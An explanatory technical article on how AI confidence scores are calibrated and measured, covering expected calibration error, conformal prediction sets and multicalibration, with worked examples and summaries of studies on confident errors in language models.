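# Average calibration and worst-case guarantees for AI confidence in safety-critical use

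## Calibration, prediction sets and what a guarantee says

A confidence score estimates the probability that an AI system's answer is right. Organisations use these scores to decide which answers a system may act on alone and which a person should check first. This works only if the scores have a known relation to how often the answers are right. The most familiar such relation is calibration, which means, for example, that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. Because calibration describes an average over many answers, a well-calibrated system can still make serious errors that go unnoticed in safety-critical uses, where a single wrong answer can injure someone or let an attack through.

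*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models on content moderation, using about 1,400 posts, prompts and chatbot exchanges from seven public test sets. Roughly half of the items were harmful. Each model had to flag each item or let it pass, and state its confidence on a scale from 1 to 10. OLMo-2-7B, a small model with openly available weights, had the smallest gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, at 4 percentage points on average. It also let through 54% of the harmful items, more than any other model tested. One of them was a statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools.

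### Where the confidence comes from

A language model produces text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and computes a probability for each token. The product of these is the probability of the whole answer:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the answer. The product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take the $T$-th root to compare answers of different lengths. For a two-way decision, Hu used a simpler method, rescaling the probabilities of the two option letters to sum to one and taking the larger as the confidence. Token probabilities exist for every answer, but outsiders cannot always see them. For example, OpenAI's interface hid them for one of Hu's reference models.

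One can also ask the model how confident it is. Any chatbot can state a percentage, and that is what users see, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out. But the percentage is generated text like the rest of the answer, and it changes with the wording of the request.

A developer can also estimate confidence by running the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. Ideally, the answers are compared by meaning, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer with different token probabilities. Finally, a developer can train a separate predictor of correctness. Hu describes one by Bachar and colleagues that takes token probabilities and stated confidence as inputs and learns which moderation cases to pass to a human.

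These sources can disagree, partly because of how developers train the models. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect calibration after ordinary next-token training, provided the distribution of the model's answers can be predicted from the question alone. That reason does not extend to models later tuned by reinforcement learning, and step-by-step reasoning before the answer can break the condition. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews studies in which tuning tends to make token probabilities less well calibrated, often leaving stated confidence better calibrated than they are. Hu found the same for all six moderators. On medical exam questions, however, *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports better scores for token probabilities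 in every model tested. No source seems to be the best calibrated in general, so a calibration result holds only for the confidence source tested.

### Average calibration and how to measure it

A system has average calibration if, for every confidence level $p$ that it reports,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

The left-hand side is itself an average, which ICLR Blogposts' *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* makes explicit by writing it out over inputs $x$:

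$$P(\text{correct} \mid p) = \sum_x P(\text{correct} \mid x)\,P(x \mid p)$$

A model can be calibrated on average and still assign 80% confidence both to an input it has a 99% chance of answering correctly and to one where that chance is 61%.

The usual measure of departure from calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ answers into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and weights each gap by the bin's share of the answers:

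$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Suppose a system answers 100 questions and uses only three confidence levels.

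| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 54 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.030 | 5.550 |
| 0.75 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 6.375 |
| 0.55 | 10 | 7 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 2.325 |
| All | 100 | 82 | 0.82 | | 0.060 | 14.250 |

The ECE is 0.060 and the Brier score is 14.25/100, or 0.1425. Each right answer in the top row adds only 0.0025 to the sum of squares, while each wrong one adds 0.9025. The six wrong answers given with high confidence therefore make up 38% of the Brier score, but they appear in the ECE only as a gap of 5 points.

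The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting its true probabilities. Someone who guesses at random among four options and always reports 25% confidence scores 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, a natural baseline. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 200 four-option questions to 15 leading models, and five of the models scored worse than this baseline.

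ECE depends on the choice of bins and doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models that stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. Such errors can cancel when results are pooled. In Hu's test, OLMo's token probabilities had an ECE of 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on benign ones. The pooled ECE was 0.127, well below the midpoint of the two, because overconfidence on harmful items offset underconfidence on benign ones in the same bins.

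When a model's calibration errors all run in the same direction, they don't cancel in the average, so the expected calibration error (ECE) equals the gap between mean confidence and success rate. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometry that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its ECE was 0.513, almost exactly the difference between its mean confidence of 0.617 and its success rate of 0.103.

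### Calibration and discrimination

If the system in the table reported 82% confidence on every question instead of using three confidence levels, it would be perfectly calibrated, because 82 of its 100 answers are right. Its ECE would fall from 0.060 to zero. But the scores would be useless for finding errors, because right and wrong answers would all get the same score. If a person reviewed the 40 least confident answers of the original system, the error rate among the other 60 would be 10%. With the constant score, the reviewer could only pick 40 answers at random, and the expected error rate among the rest would stay at 18%.

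The constant forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability of confidence scores to separate right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.66 for the original system and 0.5, the level of chance, for the constant forecaster. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination, and it rises slightly, from 0.1425 to 0.1476, when the system switches to constant confidence.

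Conversely, a poorly calibrated model can still distinguish its more accurate predictions from its less accurate ones. ICLR Blogposts describe an image classifier that reports 90% confidence on half its images, where it is right 80% of the time, and 70% on the other half, where it is right 20% of the time. A confidence threshold of 80% separates the two halves, but measuring the accuracy above that threshold requires labelled cases. Calibration is useful in practice because, when it holds, mean confidence on new, unlabelled inputs reliably estimates accuracy on them, so one can set thresholds without checking answers. ICLR Blogposts trace the belief that calibration also catches individual errors largely to an influential 2017 paper, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, which motivated calibration with the examples of a self-driving car and a diagnosis system that hand over difficult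 cases.

Hu's moderators show how much the two properties can differ in practice. Temperature scaling, a standard calibration fix, divides a model's raw scores by one constant fitted on labelled data. It cut the ECE of the token probabilities by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 but changed no decisions or rankings, so OLMo still missed 54% of harmful items. Hu also simulated sending human reviewers the half of the items on which each model was less confident. For Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, the error rate fell from 17.3% on all items to 8.4% on the remaining half. For OLMo, it fell only from 32% to about 25%, although OLMo had the lower ECE.

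Stated confidence can be a poor guide to correctness in newer models too. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six frontier models on guessing an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence either carried no information about which answers were right or tended to be higher for wrong answers. This is one narrow task, and confidence may well be more informative on others.

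### Prediction sets

A system can return a prediction set instead of a single answer with a confidence number. The set holds several candidate answers and is built to contain the right one with a chosen probability, called its coverage. (Many papers also use "coverage" for the share of inputs a system answers itself instead of deferring, which is called the answer rate here.) The main method for building these sets is conformal prediction. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) traces the simplest version, split conformal prediction, to work from 2002. Split conformal prediction treats the model as a black box and has four steps.

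1. Choose a score that is large when an answer fits the input badly. For a classifier, one minus the probability that the model gives the answer will do.
2. Take $n$ labelled cases that played no part in training, and compute the score of the right answer in each.
3. Sort the scores and pick the one at rank $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, where $\alpha$ is the error rate one is willing to accept and the brackets mean rounding up. Call it $\hat q$.
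4. For a new input, return every answer whose score is at most $\hat q$.

Suppose a moderator sorts messages into benign, harassment, threat and self-harm, and ten held-out messages give the sorted scores 0.02, 0.04, 0.05, 0.09, 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.45, 0.62 and 0.88. For 80% coverage the rank is $\lceil 0.8 \times 11 \rceil = 9$, so $\hat q$ is 0.62 and each prediction set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.38. A new message with probabilities of 0.44 for benign, 0.39 for harassment, 0.14 for threat and 0.03 for self-harm therefore has the prediction set {benign, harassment}.

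A 90% target moves the rank to 10 and lowers the threshold to 0.12, which adds "threat" to the set. At 95% the rank would be 11, but there are only ten scores, so the method has to return all four labels. That set always includes the correct label but gives the moderator no information. With ten cases, the method can't guarantee an error rate below 1/11, or about 9%, without returning every label.

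The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the held-out cases and the new case together would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed population satisfy this assumption. If the eleven cases are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new message's score is equally likely to hold any of the eleven ranks. The right label is in the set exactly when that rank is 9 or lower, which has probability 9/11, or about 82%. This coverage does not depend on the quality of the model, but a poor model produces larger sets.

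### Four questions for any guarantee

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Anyone who wants to base one on numbers like these has to ask what they are averaged over, which assumptions they depend on, which inputs they hold for, and with what statistical confidence they hold.

Failures on dangerous inputs affect an average least when those inputs are rare. Half of Hu's items were harmful. If OLMo behaved the same way on a platform where one post in a hundred is harmful, the pooled ECE of its token probabilities would be at most 0.066, but it would still miss 54% of the harmful posts. Prediction sets with 95% coverage can also fail on every threat if threats make up 5% of messages. Stronger guarantees average over smaller groups of inputs. Multicalibration requires approximate calibration within each of many chosen groups.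 A pointwise guarantee would hold for each input, but no useful prediction set can provide one in general without further assumptions.

Exchangeability is a weak assumption by statistical standards, but it is hard to satisfy in deployment. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2024) note that new data often differ from the old, that this is often impossible to detect, and that the situations where models tend to fail are the ones that break the assumption.

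An opponent deliberately breaks the assumption that new cases are drawn at random from the same population as the held-out cases. If someone rewords a threat until the moderator labels it benign with high confidence, neither the ECE nor the coverage figure applies to the resulting message. A guarantee against such an opponent has to hold for every change to the input within a stated set, called the threat model.

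Statistical confidence accounts for the chance of drawing an unrepresentative held-out sample. The 82% in the example is the average coverage over all possible samples of ten. For a particular sample, true coverage falls below 70% whenever at least nine of the ten scores land in the lowest 70% of the score distribution. If the draws are independent, the probability of this is $10 \times 0.7^9 \times 0.3 + 0.7^{10}$, or about 15%.

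A larger sample shrinks this risk, but slowly. Roth's *Uncertain* works out how many cases are needed for a property even weaker than calibration, that mean confidence equals overall accuracy. After a correction fitted on $n$ independent labelled cases, the remaining error is at most $\sqrt{2\ln(2/\delta)/n}$ with probability $1-\delta$. At 95% statistical confidence, 1,000 cases guarantee that mean confidence is within 8.6 percentage points of accuracy, and guaranteeing a gap of at most one point takes about 74,000.

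## Confident errors that good average calibration can hide

Average calibration determines the total number of confident errors (wrong answers given with high confidence), but not which inputs they fall on. Suppose a system gives 100,000 answers, all at 99% confidence, and 1,000 of them are wrong. Its accuracy matches its confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated and its ECE is zero. Now suppose 600 of those errors fall among 1,000 messages in a dialect that the training data barely included. The system is right on only 40% of these messages while still reporting 99% confidence. On the other 99,000 inputs, it makes 400 errors and is right about 99.6% of the time.

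A spot check would probably not reveal this. A random sample of 500 answers would contain about five errors, the number that 99% confidence implies. About three of the five would come from the rare class, but a reviewer would notice only by sorting the errors by class.

### How little a rare class can move the ECE

The number of answers in a bin times the bin's gap is the absolute sum of outcome minus confidence over those answers. The ECE can therefore also be written as

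$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{b}\Bigl|\sum_{i \in B_b}(y_i - p_i)\Bigr|$$

where $y_i$ is the outcome and $p_i$ the confidence, as in the Brier score. Take a class that makes up a share $m$ of all inputs, keep the confidences fixed, and change which of its answers are right. Each changed outcome shifts one inner sum by 1, so it shifts that bin's absolute value by at most 1. The class has $mN$ answers, and dividing by $N$ leaves a total change of at most $m$, however badly the system fails on the class.

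In the example, $m$ is 0.01. If the system got every input in the dangerous class wrong, the ECE would rise from zero to only 0.004. Fixing the class completely would also worsen the ECE, raising it from zero to 0.006, because the system would then be right 99.6% of the time but still report 99% confidence.

For rarer classes, the effect is too small to distinguish from sampling noise. A class that makes up one input in 10,000 can change the ECE by at most 0.0001. The accuracy measured on 10,000 answers at 99% confidence has a standard error of about 0.001, which is ten times larger.

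### Confident errors on facts a model knows

The example assumes that errors cluster and come with high confidence. Language models show both patterns, though few studies measure them together. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) looked for confident errors on facts that a model demonstrably knows. They asked three small open-weight models trivia questions from two public datasets, repeating each question six times, and counted a fact as known if all six answers were right. About two thirds of the questions in one dataset and a third in the other passed this test. When the researchers asked the known questions again with a different introduction, such as an instruction to be accurate or a request in the style of an ordinary user, 3–14% of the answers were wrong. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, had correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but answered "Arctic fox"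 when the prompt asked for truthful responses.

The study scored certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and by how much repeated answers varied in meaning. For each score, the researchers chose the cutoff that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts were on the certain side of the cutoff, depending on the model, dataset and score.

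This figure is a share of the errors, not of all answers, and "certain" can mean far less than 99%. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives a cutoff of only 0.5 for one Mistral model. However, about a fifth of the errors by that model's instruction-tuned version had a token probability of 0.9 or more.

Random slips don't explain these errors well. When token probability was used to measure certainty on one dataset, the sets of high-certainty errors under two different introductions overlapped three to five times as much as random sets of errors did. Okutomi (2026) also found in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* that confident errors in three open-weight models were not clearly more sensitive to small changes than confident right answers. Rewording a question will therefore expose some confident errors but not others.

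The models in *HACK* date from 2024 and are small by current standards, with at most 27 billion parameters. Newer models still make errors on facts they know, at widely varying rates. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested whether models could tell pairs of things apart. When a model knew both, Gemini 3.1 Pro still answered wrongly in 2–3% of cases and GPT-5.2 in about 6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 3% of cases in one setting and 19% in another.

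### An audit of a phone-sized model

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited a model with about 3 billion parameters that Apple lets developers build into apps. On 110 questions with a false premise, such as those about a property of something that doesn't exist, the model confidently made up an answer 69% of the time. On ordinary factual questions, 68% of its answers were both wrong and given with a stated confidence of at least 80%.

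Average calibration didn't hide these failures. The model's mean confidence was 98.8% and its ECE was 70 percentage points, so anyone who measured its calibration would have known not to trust the scores. But ECE on factual questions was a poor guide to how models handled false premises. Gemma-3-4B, a Google model of similar size, had an ECE only five points lower but made up answers to just 26% of the false-premise questions.

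Users would also have had little chance of spotting the errors. The researchers trained a classifier on 15 visible features of each answer, including its length, hedging and stated confidence. It separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.55, barely better than guessing. Comparing five sampled answers and withholding those that disagreed worked much better, but the system then answered only 28% of factual questions, and 17% of those answers were still wrong.

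### Evidence from frontier models

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) provides the closest real counterpart to the 100,000-answer example. Sánchez, who works at the company Toryx, asked the flagship models of six laboratories 41 questions about a synthetic set of financial documents, running each question three times. When given only the relevant documents, Anthropic's Fable 5 had a mean confidence of 92% and was right 89% of the time. For answers with a stated confidence of 90–100%, its confidence and accuracy matched to within half a percentage point. Yet 12 of its 13 errors had a stated confidence of 80% or more. Questions that required five linked look-ups accounted for seven of the 13 errors but only 17% of the answers.

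OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in each of these answers. Its accuracy was 100% on questions with two look-ups and 67% on those with five. Lowering every confidence to 83%, the model's overall accuracy, would bring its ECE to about zero without changing its accuracy on either group.

These numbers are small, since only seven distinct questions needed five look-ups. The automatic grader also marked some right answers wrong because of their format, which matters even more for the study's most striking figure. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, 72% of wrong answers across all six models had a stated confidence of 80% or more, but that share fell to about 50% under provisional regrading.

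More recent models differ widely in how often they make confident errors. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026) asked models who wrote a given text. Claude Fable 5.2 gave a wrong name with at least 80% confidence in 0.3% of all its answers, compared with 1.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 3.3% for Gemini 4 Argon. The Claude models were underconfident on this task, which helps keep such errors rare. The best current models probably make confident errors much less often than the small ones, but naming authors is an unusual task, and the ranking could differ on others.

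Models often do badly on questions that have no answer. In one part of *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark that tests models against a fully specified artificial world, GPT-5.5 had an error rate of 5.9% overall and at most 2.8% on four kinds of question, but 23.1% when the right response was "cannot determine". *HalluWorld* counts errors and doesn't measure confidence, but *When Confidence Fails* (2026) found that models kept giving confident answers to clinical questions that had no correct option. GPT-5 was the safest model in that test, but it still often made up answers.

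On the other hand, when ffrench-Constant and colleagues asked four-option questions that the models had no way of answering, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day, the strongest models tended to report about 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly. Perhaps models handle obviously unanswerable questions and fail on those that merely look answerable.

Errors also cluster when models check other models' work. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that label whether a text contains a given kind of error. Two of them, Perplexity's decision model and GPT-6-sol, had the same balanced accuracy, about 83%, at finding claims that a source document didn't support. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on faulty and faultless texts. But Perplexity's model missed 31.5% of the faulty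 texts, about five times the 5.9% that GPT-6-sol missed, so the shared score hides a large difference in risk when missed errors are what matters.

### Why errors cluster

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain part of the pattern with statistics. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no rule, so a model can't work out the ones that its training data lack. The share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, called the singleton rate, estimates how often a new question will concern a fact that never appeared. (Alan Turing devised this kind of estimate.) For a model trained on $N$ such examples, the researchers prove that with probability of at least 99%

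$$\text{error rate} \ge \text{singleton rate} - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $E$ is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question and $\delta$ measures one kind of miscalibration. For birthdays $E$ is 364. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the error rate is at least 18% minus $\delta$. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears many times, so the errors gather on obscure people.

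Ordinary next-token training tends to make the miscalibration $\delta$ small, and a model that is well calibrated in this sense straight after that training must make some errors on rare facts. But $\delta$ concerns the probabilities that the model gives to whole texts. The model could still report low confidence about an obscure birthday, so rarity explains which facts the model gets wrong better than it explains why the model is confident about them.

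Errors caused by misleading cues are more likely to be confident, because the same cue can also raise the model's confidence. Models can copy popular misconceptions from their training data. They can also wrongly answer questions that resemble familiar ones, such as whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, several frontier models treated the style of a passage as evidence of its author's age. The models that made this mistake most often stated confidences of 73–88%.

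Later training can then reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a better expected score than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The researchers propose telling the model to answer only above a confidence $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. An answer that is right with probability $p$ then has the expected score

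$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. At $t = 0.9$ an error costs nine points, and an answer with a 90% chance of being right is worth exactly as much as no answer.

Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. A test that ignored wrong answers would show an improvement, but Anthropic's net score, which accounts for them, fell slightly.

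### Measures meant to expose confident errors

Researchers have proposed alternatives to the ECE that are more sensitive to small groups of answers or to errors at high confidence. The table gives their values for the three-level system from the previous section, which answered 100 questions at 95%, 75% or 55% confidence, and for the 100,000-answer example.

| Measure | Three-level system | 100,000 answers | Value under perfect calibration |
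|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.060 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum calibration error | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Cutoff calibration error | 0.045 | 0 | 0 |
| Calibrated size ratio | 1.63 | 1 | 1 |

The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, regardless of how many answers the bin holds. It can reveal a confidence level that is badly wrong but rarely used. But small bins are noisy: the 0.15 in the table comes from only ten answers, where chance alone would shift the accuracy by about 16 points (one standard deviation). The gap is also harmless here, because the system was underconfident on those answers.

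The cutoff calibration error suits decisions that depend on a threshold. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, define it as

$$\sup_{I}\;\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[(Y - f(X))\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X) \in I\}\bigr]\bigr|$$

where $f(X)$ is the confidence, $Y$ is the outcome, and $I$ is any range of confidence values. For each range, one adds up outcome minus confidence over the answers in it and divides by the number of all answers; the measure is the largest absolute result. In the three-level system, the range from 0.75 to 0.95 gives the largest value. The advantage over the ECE is that one can estimate this quantity reliably from a limited sample, even when confidence varies continuously. But it never exceeds the ECE, and it too gives rare cases little weight. If only 1% of answers have a confidence in some range, a cutoff error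 of 0.01 is compatible with any gap there, however large.

Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026), in *Beyond ECE*, weight errors by how surprising they should be. Their calibrated size ratio is

$$\text{CSR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,:\,\text{wrong}} \frac{1}{1 - p_i}$$

An error at 55% confidence counts about 2, one at 95% counts 20, and one at 99.99% counts 10,000. One error at 99.99% among 1,000 answers therefore adds 10 to the ratio but changes the ECE by at most 0.001. A ratio of 10 means a calibrated system would need ten times as many answers at those confidences to produce the observed errors.

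The ratio is unstable in small samples because a few errors can dominate it. By the researchers' formula, the three-level system's ratio of 1.63 is only about 1.8 standard deviations above 1. The ratio is also undefined if any answer has a stated confidence of 100%.

All four measures use only each answer's confidence and whether it was right. Moving errors between inputs with the same confidence leaves all four unchanged, so none can reveal the class with 40% accuracy. Finding that class requires information about the inputs, such as their dialect, so that calibration can be checked separately for each dialect.

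### What average calibration is still good for

For many everyday decisions, average calibration is enough. Suppose someone acts whenever the confidence passes a threshold set by how bad it would be to act wrongly or to wrongly hold back. Rossellini and colleagues prove that this person's expected loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds that of the best possible rule based on the same scores by at most the expected calibration error (ECE). When the ECE is low, adjusting the scores before acting on them can therefore reduce the expected loss only slightly.

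Suppose each right answer in the 100,000-answer example earns $1 and each wrong one costs $10. Acting pays off above 91% confidence, so the organisation acts on every answer and earns $99,000 − $10,000 = $89,000. This total is the same wherever the errors fall. If the organisation could recognise the rare class and not act on those answers, it would earn $94,600, but that rule needs information beyond the confidence score, so the proof's comparison does not include it.

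The argument holds only if new cases come from the same population as the test cases, the total cost is what matters, no single error is ruinous, and errors cost the same wherever they occur. If each error in the rare class costs $1,000 instead of $10, as it might if the class consists of emergency calls, the $89,000 profit becomes a loss of $505,000. If the 1,000 errors were spread evenly over all inputs, only ten would fall in the class, and the organisation would still earn $79,100. The confidence scores and the ECE are the same in both cases.

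## Calibration within groups of inputs

In the 100,000-answer example, a calibration check on the rare dialect alone would expose the gap between 99% confidence and 40% accuracy. A system is calibrated within a group $g$ of inputs if, for every confidence level $p$ that it reports there,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p,\ x \in g) = p.$$

Multicalibration extends this requirement, approximately, to a collection of groups. Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed it as a fairness measure in *Multicalibration*. The groups may overlap, since one message can be in the dialect, come from a teenager and concern self-harm. A developer could calibrate non-overlapping groups separately, but when groups overlap, correcting the scores for one also changes scores in the others.

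The error within a group is usually the squared gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged over the group's answers:

$$K(g) = \sum_{v} P(\text{confidence} = v \mid x \in g)\,\bigl(v - P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = v,\ x \in g)\bigr)^2$$

For the dialect, this is $(0.99 - 0.40)^2$, or 0.348. The square root turns it back into a typical gap, here 59 percentage points. A system is $\alpha$-approximately multicalibrated if

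$$K(g) \le \frac{\alpha}{\mu(g)} \quad \text{for every group } g,$$

where $\mu(g)$ is the group's share of all inputs and $\alpha$ is a tolerance that the developer chooses.

### The patching algorithm

A developer can achieve multicalibration without retraining the model by using labelled cases to correct its scores. The basic algorithm has four steps.

1. For each group and each confidence level, find the gap between the score and the observed share of right answers. Square it and multiply it by the share of all inputs that are in the group and have that score.
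2. If every group is within its limit, stop.
3. Otherwise, take the group and level with the largest value and reset the score there to the observed rate. This is called a patch.
4. Go back to step 1.

This example uses inputs from *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026), with a stricter tolerance of $\alpha = 0.01$. The three inputs, A, B and C, are equally common. The system always gets A right and always gets B and C wrong, but it reports a confidence of 0.2 on A and C and 0.9 on B. The groups are {A}, {B} and {A, C}.

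| Round | Patch | Value of the patch | Confidence in A, B, C | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0.2, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.497 |
| 1 | {B} at 0.9, reset to 0 | 0.270 | 0.2, 0, 0.2 | 0.227 |
| 2 | {A} at 0.2, reset to 1 | 0.213 | 1, 0, 0.2 | 0.013 |
| 3 | {A, C} at 0.2, reset to 0 | 0.013 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

In the first round, the group {A, C} has 50% accuracy at a confidence of 0.2. The gap of 0.3 gives a value of $\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.09 = 0.06$, so the other two patches come first. By the third round, C is the only member of {A, C} still at 0.2, and the patch sets C's confidence to zero.

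Without the group {A}, the algorithm would correct the score for B, reset the scores for A and C to 0.5, and stop. The scores would then be perfectly calibrated within {B} and within {A, C}, but A and C would both have 50% confidence even though the model is always right on one and always wrong on the other.

The algorithm stops because every patch lowers the Brier score, which can't fall below zero. Roth proves that removing an average error of $\Delta$ from a set of scores lowers their Brier score by $\Delta^2$, so a patch lowers the overall score by exactly its value in the table. As long as some group exceeds its limit, the values of its patches add up to more than $\alpha$, so with $L$ confidence levels the largest value is more than $\alpha/L$. The full version of the algorithm rounds scores to a grid to keep the number of levels small. For this version, *Multicalibration for Confidence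 Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) gives a limit of $4/\alpha^2$ rounds, or 40,000 at $\alpha = 0.01$.

Adding groups doesn't always improve the final scores. In a second example from Fedorova and colleagues, the system's accuracy on three inputs is 100%, 0% and 60%, and it reports confidences of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. With one group containing the first two inputs and a tolerance of $\alpha = 0.2$, the algorithm ends with a Brier score of 0.13. If the developer adds a group of all three inputs, the best first patch raises the first and third confidences to 0.8, matching the second. The errors now largely cancel, so the algorithm stops with a worse Brier score of 0.32. A lower tolerance wouldn't separate the first two inputs again, because each group contains both.

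### Why rare groups get little protection

Confidence and accuracy both lie between 0 and 1, so $K(g)$ can't exceed 1. A group whose share of inputs is $\alpha$ or less can therefore never exceed its limit, however badly the scores fit it. The table shows what a tolerance of 0.001 permits.

| Group's share of inputs | Largest permitted $K(g)$ | Typical gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 3 points |
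| 10% | 0.01 | 10 points |
| 1% | 0.1 | 32 points |
| 0.1% | 1 | 100 points |

The dialect makes up 1% of the messages and has an error of 0.348, well above the permitted 0.1. If the developer has listed the dialect as a group, the algorithm resets the confidence for these messages to 40%. A rule that sends low-confidence messages to a person would then catch them. If the dialect made up only 0.1% of messages, the same error would be within the limit and the 99% confidence could remain.

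The limit also applies to an average over all the confidence levels in a group. A group with 10% of inputs could stay within the limit even if the model gave 100% confidence to one in a hundred answers in the group and all of those answers were wrong.

A lower tolerance helps in principle. To keep the typical gap within 5 points for a group with 0.1% of inputs, $\alpha$ would have to be 0.0000025, which would raise the limit on the number of rounds to 640 billion. The main obstacle is that a random sample contains very few labelled cases from such a group. Prediction sets with guaranteed coverage within every sufficiently large group have the same problem.

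### Results with language models

Language models answer questions on almost any subject, so an average can easily hide differences between groups of inputs. In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2024) had two 7-billion-parameter models write biographies of 8,541 people, then used a language model to split the texts into single claims and check them. They formed 77 overlapping groups from attributes of the people described. For one of the models, Llama 2, a standard correction fitted on all claims together reduced the squared calibration error to 0.00022, a typical gap of 1.5 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. In the worst group, the error was 0.058, about 260 times as large, and the gap was 24 points.

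Adding group membership to the same correction reduced the worst group's error to 0.006, or about 8 points. Small samples can't explain much of the original gap, since the noise they cause would also have appeared in the same groups after the second correction. The second correction guarantees only that mean confidence equals accuracy in each group, not at each confidence level, but its worst-group error was lower than the patching algorithm's for both models and all three sources of confidence that Liu and Wu tried.

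Detommaso and colleagues were the first to apply multicalibration to the confidence of language models. They tested four models with up to 13 billion parameters on six sets of questions. They started with the probability that a model gave to "True" when asked whether an answer was correct. To form groups, they clustered questions by meaning or had a language model answer yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether a question required at least high-school knowledge.

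The basic patching algorithm had a worse Brier score on all six sets than histogram binning, a simple method that resets each confidence level to its observed accuracy and ignores groups. Some patches contained so few labelled cases that the algorithm fitted noise in the observed rate. The researchers therefore changed it to correct all answers above or below a given confidence together, and to stop when the error on held-out cases no longer fell or when the next patch was too small.

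The modified algorithm beat histogram binning on five of the six sets, though by less than 3%. The gains within topics were larger. On law questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects, the typical gap was 36 points before any correction, 22 with histogram binning and 9 with the modified algorithm. The modified algorithm had the lowest error on 10 of 16 topics, and histogram binning had the lowest on four. Skipping small patches is statistically sound, but it removes any remaining protection for the rarest groups.

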